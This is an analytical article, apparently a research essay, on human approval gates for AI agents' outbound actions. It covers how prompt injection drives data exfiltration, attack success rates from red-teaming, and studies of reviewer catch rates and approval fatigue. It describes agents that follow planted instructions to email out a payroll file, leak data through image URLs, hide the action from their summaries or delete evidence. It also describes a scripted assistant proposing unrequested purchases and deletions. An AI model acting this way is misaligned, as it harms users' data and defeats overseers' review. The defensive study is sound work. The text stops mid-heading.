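# Human approval of AI agents' outbound actions, and why reviewers miss data exfiltration

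## What an approval gate is and how injected exfiltration reaches it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as an email account, a browser or a command line. The model writes each tool call as a short structured message containing the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient, text and attachment of an email. Ordinary software then performs the call. Many tool calls involve only the user's own files. Others are outbound actions, which can carry data outside the user's control. These include messages, uploads, public posts, pushes of code to a shared repository and even plain web requests.

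An approval gate is a step in an AI agent's software that holds a tool call until a person allows or denies it. That person is the reviewer, who is often the agent's own user, and the approval request is whatever the gate shows them. Gates let reviewers catch an agent's mistakes, such as trying to delete the wrong folder. They are also meant to stop an agent that an outsider has tricked into sending the user's private data away.

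### Prompt injection and the three conditions for exfiltration

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this works because the user's request, the web page and the email all end up in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model cannot reliably rank an instruction by where it came from. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers cannot simply stop models from following instructions written in ordinary language, because that ability is what makes them useful.

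Specialists often call this attack "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model directly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses the term "agent hijacking". The first example of harm in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it.

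Exfiltration by this route requires an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content that may contain planted instructions, and can communicate with the outside. If any one of these conditions is missing, the attack fails. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three together because, he says, nobody yet knows a completely reliable way to prevent the attack.

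That advice is hard to follow because the conditions are so easy to meet. An email account meets all of them by itself, since it holds private correspondence, accepts messages from strangers, and can send messages. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read issues filed by members of the public, read private repositories, and open pull requests that could expose private material. Data can also leave without an obvious send action. An agent that loads an image from a web address, or displays a link for the user to click, can pass data along in the address itself. When researchers reported attacks of this kind on commercial products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the outbound channel, while the model continued to follow instructions in the content it read. An approval gate also controls the outbound channel, but it has a person review outbound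 actions instead of blocking them outright.

### An inbox, a planted instruction and four stages

Suppose Dana keeps the accounts of a small firm and asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. One of the forty messages, from a stranger, has a few lines about an invoice, followed by a paragraph telling the assistant to send the firm's payroll file to an outside address. The assistant can read the file in Dana's mail, has the stranger's text in its context, and can send email. It follows the instruction and produces a tool call for an email to that address with the payroll file attached.

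The software checks the call against its rules, which require approval for outgoing mail, and pauses. A box appears on Dana's screen with some details of the email and buttons to allow or deny it. If she denies the request, the payroll file is not sent. If she allows it, the software sends the email and the assistant goes back to its summary, which may well omit the email.

A tool call passes through four stages to reach the outside world, and the leak can get through at any of them. *Routing* determines whether the call goes to a reviewer. If Dana had earlier set up an allow rule, a standing permission for a class of actions, the email might have gone out without an approval request. *Display* is what the request shows her, which could be the full address and file name or little more than "Send email?". *Decision* is her answer. *Execution* is when the software runs the approved call. At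 this stage she depends on binding, a guarantee that the software can execute only the exact action she saw and approved.

### How common approval gates are

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found runtime approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let someone configure which folders, tools or networks the agent can access, and 14 accepted written policy rules. Every system relied on at least one of the three. The researchers worked from documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports, so the count would miss a gate that a vendor had not documented.

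Fifteen of 21 systems have a gate somewhere, but they differ in what the user approves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before each shell command. Devin, another coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code change. Both count as runtime approval, but a person who approved a plan at the outset has not seen an email that the agent adds halfway through, after reading a planted instruction.

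Wang and colleagues found wide variation at the other stages too. At the routing stage, some products pause on every action in their default or restricted mode. OpenAI's Codex lets operations run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks, and asks for approval only when an operation would reach outside it. Others ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when the user's own settings require it. At the display stage, the default request in ChatGPT Actions (which lets ChatGPT call outside services) and in the general-purpose agent Manus only asked whether to allow the action. Claude Code printed the raw command, which helps a programmer but probably not Dana. At the decision stage, the most common interface offers allow, deny, and a way to remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer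 edit the arguments before the call runs.

A person reviews the agent's call, even though software already checks it, because fixed rules may not be enough. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed rule can stop every attack without also blocking legitimate requests. Suppose someone emails the agent to request a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the claim if it is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely, and the agent has no evidence at the time to tell the two cases apart. A rule strict enough to reject every false claim would therefore reject the true ones as well.

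They present this as an informal argument, and it does not show that any particular attack will succeed, but their experiments show how little the email alone reveals. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming an authority the user had never granted, and ran two of Meta's injection detectors on them. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. They also gave an open-weight model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an instruction authorising it only to read and summarise. The model sent replies to 54% of the emails with the false claim and about 50% of the neutral ones.

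Dana knows that she never asked for the payroll file to be sent anywhere, which is evidence the agent lacks. Wang and colleagues argue for human approval largely on the grounds that a user's intention can originate only with the user. I find no gap in that as an argument for asking her.

The argument is weaker when the reviewer is someone other than the user, such as an administrator, who knows less about what the user wanted. It also offers no evidence that people answer well, and the same authors describe users who face constant requests as "OK-button machines".

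### How often planted instructions steer an agent

The more often agents follow planted instructions, the more actions an approval gate has to catch. Gray Swan, a security company, tested how often this happens in a public competition with prize money, in collaboration with several AI companies and the British and US government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

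Each participant saw the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to bring about, and controlled the text at one spot in an email, file or web page. The agent then took a single turn. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a judge model found no hint of it in the agent's final answer.

Real attackers rarely know this much about their target, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. For an approval gate, though, the rates are too low in one respect, because the gate has to handle the harmful call whether or not the agent's final answer would have hidden it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about double the headline figure, while more resistant models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. These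 are not leak rates, since many of the target actions, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, had nothing to do with stealing data.

Because a successful attack must be concealed, the summary Dana reads afterward looks normal. A log of tool calls may exist, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. She may see the outgoing email only in the approval request.

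The models in the competition date from 2025. Newer ones do better on some tests and much worse on others. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and on 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content. Anthropic published a fuller set of figures with its Claude Fable 5.1 model in September 2026. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with the model's extended reasoning on.

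| Setting | Fable 5.1, no added safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

In the coding and computer-use rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser row adds a classifier that approves or blocks tool calls. The coding attacker is an automated system from Gray Swan that trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 tries at each. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive for the stronger version. The 57% therefore shows what a determined attacker can reach with enough practice on the target, rather than what to expect in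 an ordinary office.

In the coding results, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 measures the whole deployed system, not that model alone. When a filter for cybersecurity content trips, the system sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Under the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8's responses, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success.

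Agents appear much safer when tested against fixed lists of known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an automated attacker partly because the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an attacker that adapted to the assistant's context succeeded 96.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against that model across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On the later set of 110 browser scenarios in the table, Opus 5 without safeguards let through about 2%, which suggests that the surrounding software provides a good part of the protection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI security, includes successful attacks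 on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### What share of leaks a gate removes

An approval gate's catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer denies, and its miss rate is the share the reviewer approves. A false alarm is a harmless request that the reviewer denies. A catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who denies every request catches every attack but leaves the agent unable to do anything.

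The chance that a planted instruction ends in a leak is then

P(leak) = s × [(1 − r) + r × a] × (1 − b)

where

- s is the chance that the agent proposes the leak after reading the planted instruction;
- r is the chance that the proposed action goes to a reviewer;
- a is the chance that the reviewer approves it, which is the miss rate;
- b is the chance that a later barrier, such as a block on unknown destinations, stops an action that got past the gate.

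The square bracket covers the two ways an action can get past a gate. Either it never goes to a reviewer, with probability 1 − r, or it goes to a reviewer who approves it, with probability r × a.

In a hypothetical example, attackers send 1,000 planted emails, and the agent proposes a leak in response to 100 of them (s = 0.1). The gate sends 80 of those to a reviewer (r = 0.8), who approves half (a = 0.5). The 40 approved leaks and the 20 that no reviewer saw make 60. A later barrier stops half of these (b = 0.5), so 30 leaks succeed. The formula gives the same rate: 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.03.

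With no gate, all 100 proposals would have gone on to the barrier and 50 would have succeeded. The gate therefore removed 20 leaks out of 50, or 40%. The general result follows from rewriting the bracket as 1 − r × (1 − a). Without a gate the bracket equals 1, so the fraction of leaks that the gate removes is

r × (1 − a)

or the routed share multiplied by the catch rate. Here that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Neither s nor b appears in it, provided that the gate leaves them unchanged. A better model or a stronger barrier lowers the number of leaks without making the gate any better at its own job.

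Because the two factors multiply, the fraction of leaks removed can't exceed the smaller factor. If 20% of leaks bypass the gate, even a reviewer who never misses an attack removes only 80% of leaks. Improving one factor also helps more when the other is high. Sending every leak to the reviewer, instead of 80% of them, raises the fraction removed from 40% to 50% if the reviewer catches half, and from 72% to 90% if the reviewer catches 90%.

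The value of r should be measured from leaks, because a count of all the agent's actions can be badly misleading. A gate might pause nine tool calls in ten and still have an r of zero for data that leaves in an image's URL, if loading images needs no approval. An attacker who knows the product will look for that kind of exit. The factors can also affect each other. A stricter routing rule raises r, but it sends the reviewer more requests, and a tired reviewer may approve more of them.

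Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each planted email had an independent 3% chance of causing a leak, twenty of them would have a 46% chance of causing at least one. Without the gate, at 5% each, the chance would be 64%. A gate that stops 40% of leaks therefore lowers the chance of any leak by much less than 40% over many attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. If those attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 tries would be almost certain, yet in 13 of the 40 scenarios all 200 failed. A human reviewer is also unlikely to treat repeated attempts as independent, since someone who has just denied one strange email with a payroll file attached will presumably look harder at the next.

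## How often reviewers stop a dangerous request

Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent's dangerous requests. In one, paid testers working with a coding agent denied about 14% of dangerous commands. In the other, people supervising a simulated personal assistant denied about 60% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. The gap is far too wide to be chance. The experiments differed in who the reviewers were, what they saw on the screen, and what reasons they had to expect trouble.

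### One dangerous command in a coding session

The larger experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article announcing that a classifier would take over most approvals in the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

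The testers denied the command 143 times and approved it 910 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is

0.136 ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) = 0.136 ± 0.021

or roughly 11.5% to 15.7%. That covers only the luck of who happened to take part, and with a sample this large there isn't much luck left to worry about. The serious doubts concern the design.

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not give the sizes of these groups, but if the catch rate in the middle of a session was between 5% and 17%, the late group included at most about 28% of the testers, or some 300 people. A larger group would have pulled the average below 13.6%. With 300 people, the 5% figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and the decline would be very unlikely to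 be due to chance. With only 50, the interval would run from about 2% to 15%. Anthropic also does not say how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 requests before the swap were the ones who clicked quickly, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of answering many requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer at her own machine could lose credentials, unpublished code and perhaps a customer database, so she may read commands more carefully than someone paid to complete an exercise. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people behave better than usual. The published account doesn't show which effect was larger. It is also unclear how many of the testers were programmers. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart,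 which Willison (2026) reproduced in a comment on the article. The 13.6% figure would be much more worrying if they were developers, because someone who cannot read a shell command has little chance of noticing that it is dangerous.

Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say how many of them would have sent data out. "Clearly dangerous" could mean wiping a disk or uploading a folder of keys, and people may well be better at spotting the disk wipe. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers denied harmless requests. In ordinary use, people deny about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers denied routine requests at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to deny the dangerous command, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the 3% figure comes from a different group of people doing real work.

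Each tester also faced just one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether every reviewer catches some of them or a few reviewers catch them all. If every reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing each dangerous command, a reviewer who faces ten has a 77% chance of denying at least one, and perhaps of raising the alarm. If instead about one reviewer in seven reads every command and the rest read none, the chance that a given reviewer ever denies one stays at 13.6%, however many attempts there are. A security team would need to test the same people repeatedly to learn which case describes its reviewers.

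Anthropic ran the study and published it to justify making the classifier the default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low figure for humans helped the company's case. That interest doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, and an outside vendor recorded the answers, but it is a reason to want the commands, the instructions to testers and the results by session length, all of which Anthropic could release. Willison found it easy to believe that people stop reading constant requests, and called for independent confirmation only of the company's claims about prompt injection. Still, repeating the human experiment would cost little, since 200 testers would be enough to estimate a rate near 14% to within about five percentage points either way.

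### Seven actions that nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people much more like Dana: 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of sorting the inbox and calendar, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the participant had set. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with budgeting.

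Yan took the distinction between an assigned task and extra actions from AgentDojo, a test suite in which planted instructions cause the extra actions. In this script, the extra actions came from the assistant itself, not from an attacker. The experiment therefore measures whether people hold an agent to its instructions, which they would also have to do to stop an injected leak, but not how they handle an action chosen by an attacker.

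One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false alarm rate of about 6%. They therefore distinguished the two fairly well, denying unrequested actions about ten times as often as requested ones. The 59.6% is much less precise than Anthropic's figure because it rests on only 238 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about six points, but each person made seven of them, so it is probably wider.

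Approval rates also varied greatly between actions, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the share of people who approved each action, in the group that reviewed everything and in a group that had written its own rules beforehand.

| Unrequested action | Approved, reviewing every action | Approved, when their own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% (30 of 34) | 100% (31 of 31) |
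| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% (12 of 34) | 61.3% (19 of 31) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% (12 of 34) | 58.6% (17 of 29) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% (12 of 34) | 65.2% (15 of 23) |
| Read private messages | 35.3% (12 of 34) | 73.9% (17 of 23) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 61.3% (19 of 31) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% (7 of 34) | 48.4% (15 of 31) |

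For five of the seven dangerous requests, reviewers stopped the request about a third of the time, and 34 people are too few to show whether those five rates differ. The other two requests, the call and the public post, were the only outbound actions on the list. Reviewers stopped four in five of the public posts but hardly any of the calls, which is a clear difference.

By Yan's standard, approving the call was a mistake because nobody had asked for it. But Yan scored actions against the task, not by whether the participant minded them, and many people would be glad to have an assistant check their flight. Excluding the call raises the catch rate to about 68% across the other six. That is arguably the fairer figure for ordinary overreach, but it is misleading for exfiltration, because an attacker who can choose how a leak looks will try to make it resemble a helpful action like the call.

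The participants also had help that Dana would not have. Before the simulated day began, each answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, including one that described a public update the user had not requested. Minutes later, the assistant proposed such an update in plain words, and a fifth of the participants still allowed it.

### People who wrote their own rules blocked less

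Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day started. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. They blocked 39.6% of the overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed everything (95% interval 8 to 32 points, after Yan's statistical adjustments).

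The rules themselves blocked few unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 unrequested actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). These approvals accounted for about nine in ten of the unrequested actions that ran.

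An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the request arrives. In the private-data category, both actions in the script were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". It was reasonable for them to keep their options open, since they could not know what requests would come. But in 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, had then written an "ask" rule covering it, and later received a request to approve it. Participants approved 24 of those requests.

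That explains why the rules added so little, but not why people who wrote rules approved the same requests more often than people who wrote none. Part of the difference is selection, since anyone who wrote "never" was not asked, and those people were presumably the strictest. Selection can't explain all of it, because when every unrequested action is counted, including those the rules settled, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps people who have set up rules feel already protected and assume that a request that still reaches them has passed a check. Yan's data cannot confirm that, and Yan does not claim to know the cause.

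Assignment was random only for the first 100 submissions. Yan then assigned all newcomers to the rule-writing group to enlarge it. The original random sample includes only 16 rule-writers, but the gap within it is, if anything, wider, at 25 points. Participants in every group said they felt in control, including the group that let most of the overreach through.

### Catch rates across studies

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests through interfaces that showed different amounts of the agent's previous actions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of a timed browser game.

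The remaining two studies did not use approval gates. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary office tasks to do with agents that the researchers had compromised, and afterwards asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people check a coding agent's work, some of which contained faults that the automated tests missed.

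| Study | Reviewers | How common the danger was | What reviewers expected | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | A coding study | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 requests | To supervise a new assistant | 59.6% | About 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Half of requests | To judge requests | 45.0% to 75.8%, by interface | 8.3% to 14.2% |
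| Wauters | Players in 40,000 runs | About 34% of commands | Threats, against the clock | About 66% | 43% to 59% on three safe commands |
| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants | Every task | Ordinary work, with warnings of varying strength | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed something | Not measured |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible faults | Tests that might miss faults | 39% of hidden faults fixed | Not measured |

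The studies in the last two rows are better evidence about attention than about approval gates. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed something odd, which is easier than denying a request, and they included people who answered "unsure" in their count. Only 2.7% of the group with the weakest warning could say what the attack had been. The other study involved finding a hidden fault in a program, which usually takes longer than spotting a bad recipient on an email.

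The differences in the table seem to depend on whether people expected threats. Threats have to be common enough for people to expect them, but being common isn't sufficient. In Li and colleagues' study, every task contained an attack, but the participants thought they were doing ordinary work and mostly noticed nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar over a shorter span. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are tiny, but a single uneventful task seems to have been enough for people to relax.

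None of these studies compared common threats with rare ones on the same task. Yan came closest, with a third group of 44 people for whom a model approved the plainly necessary actions and referred the rest to them. Seven of the ten requests they saw were overreach, compared with seven of eighteen for the people who reviewed everything, and they knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that reviewed everything, so the higher share of bad requests came with no improvement in blocking. For real agents, the range that matters is between two bad requests in five and one in a thousand, and the only evidence about it in these experiments is the contrast between Anthropic's testers and those in the other studies.

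Warnings help people notice problems with an agent, but only modestly when the problem is data theft. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of warning, and the share of people who noticed anything was 8.6% with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's answers, and 25.0% with an alert that stopped the work when the agent produced something suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these differences are less certain than they appear. The benefit also depended heavily on the task. The interrupting alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% for an agent that searched the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% for one that leaked private information by email and then deleted the evidence. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard each problem was to check. That seems right, since people who are alerted may still miss a problem if they would have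 to go through a mailbox to find it.

What the request shows the reviewer matters more. Hossain and colleagues kept the share of malicious requests at half throughout, and the catch rate still ranged from 45.0% with a conventional prompt to 75.8% with the fullest display. Differences in what the requests showed probably also explain some of the gap in catch rates between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. A reviewer can see the consequence of "Post publicly that you're going traveling" in the request itself, but has to work out what would follow from a shell command.

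One group of Yan's participants, all using the same interface on the same day, stopped between 12% and 79% of the unrequested actions, depending on how sensible the action seemed. That range is wider than any difference between studies in the table. A catch rate depends on the requests as well as the reviewers, so a rate quoted by a vendor is incomplete without a description of the dangerous requests.

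### Which figure fits real use

For a person who approves a coding agent's commands all day, the best available estimate is 13.6%, though 5% may be closer after a long run of requests. Anthropic's experiment is the only one in the table in which a dangerous request appeared once, unannounced, among routine ones while the reviewer had other work to do, as it would in a real attack. The estimate also fits what people say about their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that oversight varied with risk, trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. Few of these factors would lead someone who trusts the agent and has a deadline to check requests more carefully.

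Dana sees an occasional request, in words she understands, about her own firm's files, so her catch rate is probably well above 14%. Yan's 60% is the closest match, but it looks optimistic because supervising the assistant was the participants' whole job for eleven minutes, two in five requests were ones they might want to refuse, and no attacker had disguised the requests. Having real money and data at stake would push her rate up. If 80% of leaks reach a reviewer, as in the earlier example, a gate removes about 48% of leaks if reviewers match Yan's catch rate and about 11% if they match Anthropic's.

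None of these studies measured how often people deny an outbound action caused by a planted instruction when they are doing their own work, with their own data, and attacks are as rare as they are in practice. Usage records don't provide that rate either. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but if fewer than 3% of requests are dangerous, users could be catching all of them or none. Anthropic did look for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. That figure leaves out the dangerous requests that users denied, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

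Leaks that reviewers approved are hard to count because they look like any other approved request in the log, and the reviewers don't know they have anything to report. Companies already test their staff with harmless fake phishing emails. Adding harmless fake requests to employees' real agent sessions, with their general consent, would give a figure much closer to the true rate at which reviewers stop dangerous requests than any study with hired testers.

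## Approval fatigue and the rarity of attacks

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. This is usually called approval fatigue, the loss of attention to approval requests as they repeat, but the term covers two effects. One is habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they have seen many times. The other occurs because attacks are rare. After a long run of harmless requests, a reviewer expects the next one to be harmless too, even if every request looks new.

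Approval fatigue and the rarity of attacks may need different remedies. A redesigned approval request, for example, might restore some of reviewers' attention, but attacks would be as rare as before. The two effects occur together in ordinary work, so the useful experiments vary either the amount of repetition or the share of threats while holding the other roughly constant.

### Repeated warnings get less attention

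People habituate to security warnings almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, to study people looking at these warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that.

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), several of the same researchers scanned 15 people at the same hour on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to stop the decline.

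People may look less at a warning and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three of its apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. Among students who always saw the same warning design, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55%.

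Rarity can't explain that fall, because more than a third of the warnings (2,695 of 7,248) listed a forbidden permission. The students weren't overwhelmed either, since they averaged fewer than five warnings a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. Over the 71 or so warnings that a student saw in three weeks, this cuts the odds to about 15% of their starting value.

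For a second group of students, the store changed the appearance of the warning every time, and their refusals fell only from 87% to 76%, ending 21 percentage points above the first group's. Both groups had the same opportunity to learn that the risky apps were harmless, so the gap points to the warning's design. Some of the decline in both groups may still be due to boredom with the exercise or to that learning, which would be a reasonable inference rather than a failure of attention.

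It isn't clear how well varying the prompt's design would work for a coding agent that asks for approval a hundred times a day. Varying the design of warnings slowed the loss of attention in people who saw 160 a day in a scanner, but they didn't have to decide whether to allow anything.

Browser records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. These included SSL warnings, which Chrome displayed when it could not verify a site's identity. The most common cause, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust, accounted for 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates caused 18% of the SSL warnings, and people clicked through 57% of those. People were also quicker with the more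 common error, clicking through half of those warnings within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. It is weaker evidence than the app store experiment, because the most common error may also have been the most often harmless.

### Rare threats are missed more often

Most research on how rarity affects detection comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

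Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set of cases where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the difference can't be explained by how hard they were to see.

Miss rates can be much higher when targets are even rarer. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to spot.

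The effect also appears when people judge one item at a time, as they do with an approval request, rather than search a crowded suitcase X-ray. *You shall not pass* reports experiments on spotting fake IDs in which people decided whether faces matched. They made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches, even when the rarer kind made up a fifth of the total.

The closest experiment to reviewing an agent's outgoing mail is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018). Participants did a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information. Each handled 300 emails, so the amount of repetition was the same, but attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

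The sample was only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% result comes from 11 people who saw three attacks each. The result agrees with the other research on the direction of the effect, but 33 attacks are far too few to estimate its size for email.

Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because filters that remove more attacks leave people worse at catching the ones that remain. Similarly, an agent whose model resists prompt injection better should propose fewer leaks, but its reviewer will probably approve a larger share of them. The better model should still let fewer leaks through overall, with the reviewer providing less of the protection. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher prevalence and three of 10 at the lower.

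Papers differ on how hard the effect is to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as particularly difficult to mitigate. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses were easy to reduce when people could correct their answers. Perhaps some misses are slips, in which a person who has given the same answer fifty times gives it again before they have finished looking. An approval gate could catch these slips only if it waited a few seconds after the click before sending, because Dana can't take back a sent email.

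*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. Rarity made people reluctant to report a target when they were told after each answer whether they had been right, but had little or no such effect without this feedback. Reviewers of AI agents rarely get such feedback, since someone who approves a leak may never find out, so the effect might be weaker at an approval gate than in Wolfe's laboratory.

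I would not count on it. Feedback seems to work because people learn from it how rare the targets are, and reviewers can learn that in other ways. If Dana denies a harmless request, her task stalls and she soon sees why. If she approves a leak, the assistant carries on as it does after any other approval, so she learns to think of approving as safe and denying as a mistake.

### How suspicious a request must look before denying it makes sense

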